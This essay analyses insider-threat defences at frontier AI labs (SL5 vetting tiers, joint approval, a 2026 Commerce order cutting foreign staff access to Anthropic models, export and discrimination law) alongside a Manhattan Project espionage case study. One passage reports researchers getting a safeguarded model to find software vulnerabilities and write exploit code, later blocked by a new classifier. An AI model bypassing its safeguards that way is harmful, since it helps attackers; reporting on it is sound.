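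These figures assume that spies are scattered at random, but the attacker described in the draft would place them deliberately. RAND's experts gave the most capable states a better than 80 percent chance of getting their own candidate hired at a typical target. If two attempts succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of placing two people would be at least 64 percent. Getting both into the right tiers would be harder, but an attacker with a billion dollars and several years could wait for promotions or use one planted employee to recruit a colleague. Joint approval therefore protects less well against the states that SL5 is meant to stop than against a lone thief.

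Rotating the duty helps, as US government guidance on dual authorization suggests. If software picks one of the 20 custodians at random for each request, a hostile engineer with one accomplice among them has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that person. Otherwise, the request goes to somebody who may wonder why it was made. The physical limit on traffic helps more, because two conspirators can't authorize an exception to it. They would have to carry a storage device out past the controls at the door and decrypt it.

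The draft also lets each lab decide which commands need dual authorization, so a lab in a hurry could keep that list short and still say it follows the rule.

### A researcher with closed records

Suppose a lab wants to hire an engineer who spent 28 years in a country whose universities and police don't answer American inquiries, and then five years at a company in Toronto. The lab can confirm who the engineer is, check government sanctions lists and call the Toronto employer. But nobody will be able to confirm or refute most of the answers on the disclosure form.

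This is already a problem at SenL-1, because the form applies to every tier. If the lab treats an unconfirmed answer as a failure, the engineer can't take even an ordinary office job there. But a foreign intelligence service could exploit a policy of passing such answers by sending all its candidates from places with closed records. The sensible course is to treat the answer as no evidence either way and rely more on access limits, but the draft has no rule on this. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for offices abroad as an open question, and it was still on the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* page in June.

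Citizenship is also an awkward way to frame the question, because a lab needs a rule for missing years regardless of whose they are. An American who spent a decade working in a closed country has the same gap as the engineer, while a Canadian who never left Ottawa has excellent records.

At SenL-3 the engineer has to report foreign contacts. Because the engineer's parents and old friends live abroad, that could mean a report every week, while a colleague from Ohio may have nothing to report. The burden is uneven, but the duty suits someone with an unverifiable history better than a records check does, because it concerns what happens after hiring. It could even protect the engineer, since someone who has already told the lab about a brother abroad can more easily tell it when an official visits him.

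The interviews at SenL-4 would let the engineer explain the missing years in person, and referees in Toronto could describe the last five years. A former professor might be unreachable, or might have to answer to the security service the lab is worried about. The lab would then be judging the engineer's 33 years mainly on the last five. At SenL-5 the gap is just as large, and a mistake would do more harm. The draft does not settle whether such a person can be admitted to the top tier.

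The engineer can still do a good deal of work without that tier, such as working on less sensitive models and designing experiments on the protected network, under escort if the March rule stands. At SenL-4, the engineer could apparently also request an operation on the weights for a custodian to approve. Signed code may help most, because the engineer can write a training program that runs inside an enclave, and the lab can judge the program without establishing what the engineer did at 22. However, a reviewer might miss a well-hidden flaw, and an enclave can't hide the training recipe from the person who writes the program.

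### Provisional access

The draft allows provisional access, which lets someone start work before vetting is complete if the lab adds compensating controls. These are extra restrictions that stand in for the missing check, and the companion document specifies them. Reasonable examples would be an escort, closer logging, permissions that expire and exclusion from joint approvals. KnowBe4 similarly started new staff in a restricted area.

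This provision comes closer than anything else in the draft to accommodating people with unverifiable histories, but it assumes that the check will eventually finish. If it never finishes for the engineer from the closed country, the lab would have to withdraw the access or keep renewing it. After a few renewals, the lab would in effect have created an unacknowledged sixth tier.

An openly defined tier for such people seems better than a temporary exception that never ends. But it would probably need stronger controls than a short wait for a reference does, because the risk accumulates. If a hostile employee has a 1 percent chance each month of getting around the restrictions, the chance is about 6 percent over six months and 30 percent over three years.

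### A government path, and Nevo's national programme

Another open question is whether private vetting of staff can ever suffice for SL5. In March, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that labs might need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. The June working copy describes two options. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate staff and decide who passes, which the SL5 Task Force considers the strongest assurance available. Otherwise, a lab could run the SenL tiers itself, preferably with information from the government. The wording may still change, and the Task Force describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research.

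The partnership would do little for the engineer, because the US government ordinarily gives security clearances only to citizens. Shared information might help more, since an intelligence agency may know a name that isn't in any public record.

In 2025, Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had already proposed a larger role for the government, with a two- to three-year national programme led from the White House and covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. Nevo argues for public money on the grounds that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and that a company falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

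Nevo's programme also pairs vetting with access limits. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, would develop screening for AI staff with the agency that handles most government background investigations. Nevo accepts that this might need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The programme would also help labs secure every route to the weights so that no insider could copy or alter them alone. Staff who received threats would have a clear way to contact the government, which matters to anyone whose family a hostile state could reach.

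The most secure data centres would belong to the government and cost tens of billions of dollars, and only vetted people needed on site could enter. Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an employee's credentials. These attacks would test how much a hostile insider can do when the access limits are working, which the draft standard leaves to estimates.

Expert opinion gives some support to putting access limits first. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways to improve AI security. The ten they rated most important include permission rules for AI agents, chips that protect data while they process it, and tamper-proof hardware for weights, but not background checks. The paper still recommends better checks for sensitive jobs. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing,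 though this gives them no obvious reason to play down vetting.

Both the Task Force and Nevo want to prepare SL5 without imposing it yet, and Nevo argues that preparing the tools needn't slow AI development. That is plausible for a shielded building, which can stand half-used until a lab needs it, but less so for vetting. A lab that waited until it activated SL5 would have to vet 2,000 people in six months, or about 77 a week. If it started early, the checks would begin to go out of date after 13 to 18 months, so staff would have to keep renewing them for a level of security the lab might never use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that SL5-style requirements, which can include questions about sex and drugs and prior approval for conferences abroad, would probably do severe damage to recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

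## The June 2026 order against foreign employees' access at Anthropic

The SL5 draft leaves open how a lab should screen staff who are not US citizens. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department took a blunter approach, requiring Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

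The order lasted 18 days. It is the closest any lab has publicly come to testing limits on staff access by nationality, but it was a poor test because Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers, and the government was mainly worried about what people outside the company might do with them.

### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that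 failed. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same things.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality, so a British employee needed the same permission as a Chinese one.

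Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the exemption and notes that the limits on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

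| Period | Could foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence? | Could foreign staff use Fable 5 without a licence? | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Yes | Yes | Fable 5 open to all, Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No | No | Both models off |
| 26 to 30 June | Yes | No | Approved US organisations regaining Mythos 5 |
| After 30 June | Yes | Yes | Fable 5 back on 1 July, Mythos 5 for approved organisations |

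For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one built for the public. Commerce was probably deciding on each release separately, with employees' access depending on what each decision happened to include, since the difference makes no sense as a judgement about the staff.

### What happened inside the company

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its foreign employees, and Just Security reports that the company cut off their access. Anthropic has not said publicly whether American staff kept using the models internally, or which research projects stopped.

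According to New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV, managers' explanations changed several times, and nearly a week later many employees still did not know why the government had acted. One asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Messages like this show how the order affected morale, but they don't describe a delayed experiment or an idle team.

At least one piece of technical work went ahead while Anthropic's foreign staff could not use Fable 5 without a licence. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model. In more than 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported. Days earlier, Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on a model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

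The speed of the fix doesn't refute that warning. Foreign researchers may have been able to work on the classifier without access to Fable 5, and nobody has published how long the work would have taken with everyone available.

Measuring how much excluding foreign staff harms a lab would require a case where they lose access and their American colleagues keep it. In June, customers lost access too, and senior technical staff spent much of their time negotiating with the government. Eighteen days is also too short for many people to find a job in another country.

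A future order might cover only staff. Anthropic couldn't sort millions of customers by citizenship within 90 minutes, but a lab already has most of the records it would need to sort its employees, because employers have to check each new hire's right to work. The Commerce Department sends such orders as private letters, so if customers kept their access, outsiders might never learn that a lab had cut off a third of its researchers.

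### Who counts as foreign

The order relied on an old concept in export law called the deemed export. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to another country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which defines that country as the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". For example, explaining a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco counts as exporting it to China.

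US permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule. According to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in October was a Saudi national with a green card. An order like Anthropic's would not have restricted that engineer. A background check might not have helped either, because the engineer had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, all of which an American investigator could check.

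The rule also depends little on where someone grew up. The engineer in the previous section's example, who has 28 years of closed records and five years in Toronto, would count as Canadian after becoming a permanent resident of Canada. The rule is easy to apply because a lab can confirm someone's status in an afternoon, but the lab would learn almost nothing about those 28 years by doing so.

### What counts as a release

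Lawyers disagree about whether using a model is a "release" of technology. Fable 5 users get answers but never see the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

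Commerce could answer that a rival can use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the replies. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with much effort, recover the source code from object code, yet export rules don't treat releasing object code to a foreigner inside the country as a deemed export. If that possibility doesn't make the release an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

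Export control fits model weights much better, because weights are the technology itself. The government's clearest legal case therefore concerns the few employees who can handle weights. RAND and the SL5 draft would also vet these employees most closely. The law is unsettled even in their case, because a Biden-era rule put weights under export control but the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it.

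Just Security argues that some of a model's answers can also be controlled technology, for instance when a tester gets an unreleased model to explain something that export law restricts. A lab could then break the rules without anyone copying a file, and it might not know in advance which question would cause a violation.

### An example plan with three grades

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. Many use a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may access export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

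Just Security recommends such a plan for every frontier lab whose foreign staff might reach controlled information. Most firms log who opened which stored file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what staff ask internal models and the models' outputs.

The plan below combines Just Security's grades of vetting with access limits from earlier sections. It uses invented numbers for the same hypothetical lab of 2,000 people.

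| Grade | Work | Check on the person | Limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,680 people) | Products, office work and research with released models | Immigration status and government lists | No unreleased models |
| 2 (300 people) | Querying and testing unreleased models | Review of contacts with certain countries | Logged questions and answers, no weights |
| 3 (20 people) | Moving weights or disabling safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, finances, foreign influence and continuous vetting | Joint approval and permissions that expire |

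An Indian citizen on a work visa who maintains the billing system would be in grade 1, and the lab would ask nothing about the employee's family or past. Under the June order, that employee could not have used Fable 5 even to fix a bug in that system. A Brazilian with a green card who copies weights between data centres doesn't count as foreign under export law, but would be in grade 3 and face the full investigation, as would an American in the same job.

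The plan would also need far fewer licences. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 staff are foreign persons, spread evenly across the grades. Each application covers one person, so a rule like the June order would require 600 applications. Under the plan, at most 96 foreign staff in grades 2 and 3 might need a licence, and only if their work gave them access to controlled material. Some of the 96 would come from partner countries whose nationals can receive certain controlled technology without a licence.

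### Chinese nationals and weapons tests

No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained researchers at the top of the field. If their work involves controlled technology, the lab has to apply for a licence and keep them away from that work while it waits. Officials use the employee's résumé to judge the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it shouldn't, so a licence system based on nationality still depends on personal history that they may be unable to confirm.

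Tests of whether a model could help build weapons are harder still, because they are meant to draw out dangerous answers, and some answers might fall under the stricter rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The government's policy under ITAR is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude them from certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but not from frontier models in general.

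Access limits can't solve this problem, because a tester who isn't allowed to read the answers can't run the test. Vetting can't solve it either, because a Chinese researcher could pass every check in grade 3 and still be barred from the tests. The exclusion would probably affect a small team, but safety researchers at a lab may care about those tests more than almost anything else the lab does.

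Just Security argues that access should otherwise depend on a person's contacts and conduct. Its proposed review of foreign contacts comes from a section of the ITAR under which nationality alone does not bar access. That section also takes into account continuing contact with nationals of certain countries.

The word "nationals" could undo much of the distinction. Anyone with parents in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so a strict reviewer would flag nearly every researcher from China but few from Denmark. The lab would have to judge what kind of contact it is and whether anybody could exploit it, and a lab that fears another letter from Washington may prefer to deny access.

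### Exclusion compared with vetting and access limits

The June letter revived industry fears of the ban on foreign staff that Trump administration officials had floated earlier. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully with the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a general rule of this kind could make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them.

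Exclusion has some advantages. A lab can apply it within a day, while a serious background investigation takes months. It also covers foreign staff who come under pressure only later. A short exclusion does less harm than a permanent one, and the official who spoke to Axios in June said the lockdown would last weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

The value of excluding foreign staff depends on how much more likely they are to be hostile. Suppose that three of the hypothetical lab's five hostile employees are among its 600 foreign persons, which would make foreign staff 3.5 times as likely to be hostile as everyone else. Excluding all 600 would remove those three and 597 honest colleagues. If the lab then picked 50 of the remaining 1,400 at random for its most sensitive system, the expected number of hostile people with access would be about 0.07, compared with 0.125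 if it picked from all 2,000.

Picking the 50 from all 2,000 staff and vetting them, as in the earlier example, lowers the number to about 0.06, slightly further than excluding 600 people would. If four of the five hostile employees were foreign, exclusion would lower it more, to about 0.04, but nobody knows the real proportion.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. Citizenship would largely remove the deemed-export problem, since a new citizen is no longer a foreign person, but it would not change who the person's relatives are or fill the gaps in their records.

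The lab could also rely on access limits alone and ask nobody about their past. That works as quickly as exclusion, but releasing controlled technology to even one foreign person legally counts as an export, no matter how short the access list is or how good the logs are. The lab would therefore still have to know the citizenship and immigration status of everyone on the list.

That requires much less than vetting does. The lab can confirm the fact in question, and a shorter list affects fewer people.

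### Discrimination and screening law

US law limits employers' freedom to exclude foreign staff on their own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by national origin in hiring or in the terms of a job. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. Export law doesn't treat the protected groups as foreign persons, so the two sets of rules are roughly compatible.

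A ban on giving temporary visa holders access to a lab's weights would shut out more people than a ban on everyone born in China, but it would be easier to defend in court. It might not break the federal rule on citizenship status, though other laws could still protect visa holders. Singling out people born in China, including those who are now American citizens, would invite a national-origin claim.

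Both laws allow for national security. The immigration statute lets employers treat people differently by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and Title VII has an exception for people who have not met a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order. Anthropic therefore had a much stronger defence for cutting off foreign staff under the June order than if it had acted on its own initiative.

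Limits based on role are legally safer because the same rule applies to everyone in the job. They could still cause legal trouble if managers always decided that Chinese-born researchers didn't need access. A review of foreign contacts carries a similar risk if the lab reviews only people with foreign names. Asking everyone in grade 2 the same questions would reduce that risk and also identify Americans with undisclosed business partners abroad.

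California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is an obstacle to vetting because it sets disclosure rules for reports bought from outside firms. Congress could override the parts of this and similar state laws that hinder counterintelligence checks. Just Security suggests doing this only for defined sensitive roles and keeping the protections for everyone else. A lab that uses its own investigators might avoid some of the disclosure rules, but state privacy rules would still limit what they can collect.

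### Government help since June

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offers labs help with vetting. The memorandum lists this help only as something its partnerships with AI companies "may include", along with shared threat intelligence, joint security research and better protection for data centres. The work depends on available funds, and the memorandum gives no company or employee a right to any of it.

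It also omits most of what a lab would need to know: which staff the government would check, what standard it would apply, how long the checks would take, and whether a rejected researcher could appeal. The 120-day deadline for the partnerships passed in early October. It is unclear whether the agencies have vetted anyone at a lab since then.

Commerce still has the power it used to issue the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Four House members had asked Commerce in June what standard it applied and whether it would treat other developers the same way,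 in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Without a published standard, a lab can't tell which of its next models its foreign staff will be allowed to use, so it has a reason to keep those staff off critical work.

The labs have meanwhile been expanding their own security teams. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), staff had raised concerns about the company's security before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some former employees were not surprised by the recording device found in October. Ma reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence in 2024 and more than three times as many in 2026, and that companies are offering former intelligence officers $500,000. These teams can't get access to foreign archives, but they can watch for the kind of signs that Google missed with Linwei Ding.

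## The Manhattan Project: compartments and scientists from abroad

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the United States' most secret project of the Second World War. It relied on scientists who had fled Germany, Italy and occupied Europe, where no American investigator could ask about their pasts. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, tried to protect the work by dividing it into compartments, and most of the workforce never learned what it was making. But at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at least three people passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

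### Scientists whose pasts nobody could check

Many of the refugees came through Britain, which agreed in August 1943 to work on the bomb with the United States and Canada. Nineteen British Mission scientists went to Los Alamos, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, and some of the refugees among them held senior jobs. Rudolf Peierls, who was born in Germany, led research on implosion, a way of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Otto Frisch, another émigré, led the team that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs.

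*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional study of the spy cases by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reports that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have come much later without their British and Canadian colleagues. They still believed this a year after learning that the most damaging spy had belonged to the British Mission, which makes the claim more credible. The committee's staff also acknowledged that nobody could fully investigate two of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Bruno Pontecorvo, because they had spent most of their lives in Germany and Italy.

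Groves sometimes judged such people himself. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the British Mission, had a wife and family trapped in occupied Poland and had refused to take British or American nationality. According to Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Groves accepted him only after James Chadwick, the head of the mission, intervened and Groves interviewed Rotblat himself. An interview could not show whether anyone was threatening Rotblat's family, so Groves must have relied partly on Chadwick's word.

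### Groves's compartments

Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew only about their own part of the project. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Production workers at both sites had no idea what the material was for, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the early laboratory. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without General Groves's permission.

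In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves gave two reasons for these rules. People who knew only what their jobs required could not give away anything else, and they would get on with the work instead of satisfying their curiosity. In a passage of the memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he also wrote that he wanted nothing published that disclosed vital information or drew attention to the project, especially in magazines that a knowledgeable enemy might read. He was wary even of internal paperwork, and in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* he called putting things on paper "just a security hazard".

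The rules were designed largely with Germany and Japan in mind. The project's existence was secret, so even a worker who knew little could alert the enemy by talking about it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that security officers who had to keep tens of thousands of people quiet could not concentrate on screening the few who would learn the most.

About 200,000 people in the three countries took part, and the committee estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. It attributed this partly to compartments and partly to education. A labourer at Oak Ridge could have walked through the whole plant without being able to explain how it worked.

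### Why Los Alamos had fewer barriers

Groves wanted compartments inside Los Alamos too, and he first planned to put its scientists in uniform. He backed down because many prospective recruits objected, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, insisted on free discussion inside it and in return accepted tight controls on outside contact.

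Under rules Oppenheimer had settled by June 1943, staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This test was looser than need-to-know, because staff didn't have to show that the document was essential to their job. Group leaders could give someone access to specific information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. Oppenheimer didn't regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking.

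The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists from different groups discussed technical problems. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, suggested it, and Edward Teller ran it. Seidel reports that Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would also understand why they had to keep it secret.

Groves eventually allowed the colloquium because it was good for morale. He let scientists attend but not technicians, and he banned discussion of production schedules or engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy describes that information, which included when material for the bomb would be ready, as vital to Los Alamos.

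The barriers around the laboratory were much stricter. A guarded fence more than nine feet high surrounded it, censors read personal letters from December 1943 onward, and for a long time residents could leave the area only in an emergency. Night patrols looked for secret papers that scientists had forgotten to lock away, and found about 30 a week.

### How a British assurance replaced an American check

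Klaus Fuchs had sympathised with communism since his student days in Germany. He fled to Britain in 1933, trained as a physicist and in 1941 joined Peierls on the British bomb project. The British government knew by then that Gestapo reports had named him as a communist. The reports were accurate, but the government had no way to check them, and the Gestapo had an obvious motive to smear a refugee.

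*What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but he received clearance after Peierls vouched for him. In his confession, Fuchs recalled associating mainly with Marxists for six years in Britain before the war, so an investigator could have learned about his politics without visiting Germany.

Better information might not have changed the decision. Kassimeris and Price write that Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs during the war because winning was the priority. The Soviet Union was an ally from 1941, and many people with similar sympathies never passed it any information.

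According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves insisted that Britain clear its scientists before sending them to America. The British gave written assurances that Fuchs was loyal, and the Americans did not ask for the evidence because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained, Britain was a sovereign nation. Groves therefore did not learn that MI5 had hesitated over clearing Fuchs.

According to an FBI case summary, the Manhattan Project's security office never asked the bureau to investigate anyone in the British Mission. Under an April 1943 agreement, the FBI could not start such an investigation without a request from military intelligence. The bureau had an interest in blaming someone else for the failure, but Groves confirmed the main point on the day Fuchs was arrested, when he said that the British government had vouched for him.

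The same thing happened after the war. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the new US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for a visit to attend a conference about which wartime secrets the three countries could declassify. The commission agreed 16 days later. The FBI found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name.

British monitoring did no better that year. The security officer at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory where Fuchs then worked, was suspicious of him, and MI5 watched him for several months from January. MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

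Decoded Soviet messages eventually exposed Fuchs. In 1949 the FBI connected one to a document he had written in 1944. It also noted that his name was on a captured German list of communists, and that his sister in Massachusetts had married a former Communist Party member. American investigators could have learned of the marriage in 1944, although it would have been weak evidence. Fuchs pleaded guilty and received 14 years in prison in March 1950, as *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts.

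### What Fuchs could see and what he passed on

Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a process that Oak Ridge used to separate uranium-235. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to that research at Columbia. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, though he was reluctant to go and Chadwick had tried to prevent it. In a letter published with a commentary by Brian Cathcart, Chadwick argued that Fuchs's special skills lay in diffusion and asked a colleague to make sure Bethe didn't request him.

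Fuchs's transfer to Los Alamos undid one of Groves's main barriers. Groves had forbidden discussion there of the engineering at Oak Ridge, but Fuchs already knew the theory behind the plant, and he now also learned how to design the bomb. Once he knew both subjects, limiting what colleagues told him could no longer keep them separate.

Fuchs worked under Bethe in the theoretical division until Bethe left in January 1946, and stayed at Los Alamos until that June. Bethe told a newspaper that Fuchs "knew everything we did" and could read any document on the hydrogen bomb, although he wasn't working on it. He also told the FBI that Fuchs never tried to draw secrets out of colleagues and hardly needed to ask questions. Bethe had just learned that Fuchs was a spy, and hindsight may have affected his recollections. But before Fuchs was exposed, Oppenheimer had written that the British Mission had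 complete access to all information and reports at Los Alamos, even in areas where it played no direct part.

Strict compartments would have kept Fuchs away from the hydrogen bomb papers and probably from much of the other divisions' work, but not from the theory of the atomic bomb's design, because he was helping to develop it. Bethe called him one of the most valuable men in the division, so the laboratory would also have lost useful work by keeping him out altogether.

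According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on gaseous diffusion, the weapons work at Los Alamos and later research at Harwell. In his confession, he claimed he had tried to concentrate on the results of his own work. If so, the colloquium and the open library may have contributed less to the leak than his job did, but he had reason to play down how much he had taken from colleagues.

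Victor Weisskopf, another physicist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of research to ignore. Weisskopf thought only a highly skilled scientist could have understood such information if Fuchs delivered it aloud, but that a number of written pages would have been enough to explain the bomb's construction. This supports Groves's caution about paper, although a laboratory can hardly do complicated physics without writing it down.

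Groves and Oppenheimer each estimated that Fuchs had advanced the Soviet bomb by up to a year. The committee estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo and two others had together advanced it by 18 months or more. These were informed guesses by people who had not seen Soviet records. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and it did not know about another spy at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall.

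Fuchs was also careful to look trustworthy. He was known for following the security rules strictly, so the night patrols were more likely to catch honest but forgetful scientists. Martin Deutsch, a physicist at the laboratory, told the FBI that almost every scientist there had joined in discussions about whether to tell the Soviet Union about the research, and that Fuchs was the only one he knew of who had not. Bethe, however, said that Fuchs had behaved like everyone else when the scientists discussed sharing information with other countries. On either account, a security officer listening for suspicious opinions would have had no more reason to suspect Fuchs than to suspect his colleagues.

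### Hall, Greenglass and place of birth

| Spy | Born in | Work at Los Alamos | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany | Theoretical physicist | Detailed written data on bomb design and uranium separation |
| Theodore Hall | United States | Youngest scientist at the laboratory | Data on implosion and other parts of the design |
| David Greenglass | United States | Army machinist, later foreman of a workshop | Sketches and descriptions of the bomb and its parts, and names of staff |

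Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18. The Department of Energy says his information was an important supplement to Fuchs's and also confirmed it. Neither man knew that the other was a spy. Sarah Pruitt writes on History.com that the public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, when the United States released the decoded Soviet messages.

Greenglass worked on moulds for explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct a blast inward. Because the project was compartmentalized, he didn't know he was helping to build an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from spies working for the Soviet consulate in New York, who wanted to recruit him.

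Greenglass's testimony suggests that he later learned far more than his duties required. Even so, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him as the least damaging of its four cases. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the lenses, he couldn't provide it. A courier who had collected papers from both Greenglass and Fuchs offered to visit Greenglass again, but the courier's superior replied that only Fuchs was worth the trip.

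Greenglass did less damage than Fuchs, and narrow access may be part of the reason, since technicians could not attend the colloquium. But Greenglass also had no scientific training and might have understood little of the colloquium even if Groves had let him in, so comparing the two men can't show how much of the difference was due to the access rules.

Two of these three spies were American-born, so a ban on foreigners would have missed both. A fairer test of whether foreign birth predicted betrayal is to compare the rate of spying in each group. Fuchs was one of 19 in the British Mission, or about 5 percent, which is probably much higher than the rate among Americans at Los Alamos. But the mission's rate depends on one person. If Chadwick had succeeded in keeping Fuchs in New York, its known rate at Los Alamos would have been zero.

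Communist ties were a better clue. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16, and Allan Nunn May, a British-born physicist who gave the Soviet Union uranium samples in Canada, had been a committed communist before the war. Both men had lived in friendly countries, where investigators could have asked about their pasts. The army still assigned Greenglass to Los Alamos. Excluding everyone with such ties would have removed both men, but also many loyal scientists.

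Checks on the spies' finances would probably have revealed little. Greenglass received $850 for his wartime spying, and the committee thought money had not been an important motive for the others. Soviet agents pressed small payments on them, partly to make later blackmail possible.

The committee placed its four cases among the few hundred people with the most valuable access. Three of them were proven spies, and adding Hall brings the number of spies to four. If "a few hundred" means 400, the rate is 1 in 100, four times the invented rate in the earlier example of a lab with 2,000 staff. This estimate is rough, but the rate was probably high because Soviet intelligence looked for people with valuable access and paid little attention to ordinary workers. Limiting access to a small group therefore also narrowed the search for recruits, although Fuchs had volunteered.

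The committee concluded that personnel security matters more than physical barriers and document controls. Its evidence supports better checks on people with wide access, but not this general ranking. The committee studied spies who had got past whatever vetting there was, and it could not count the thefts that compartments had prevented among the other 200,000 people.

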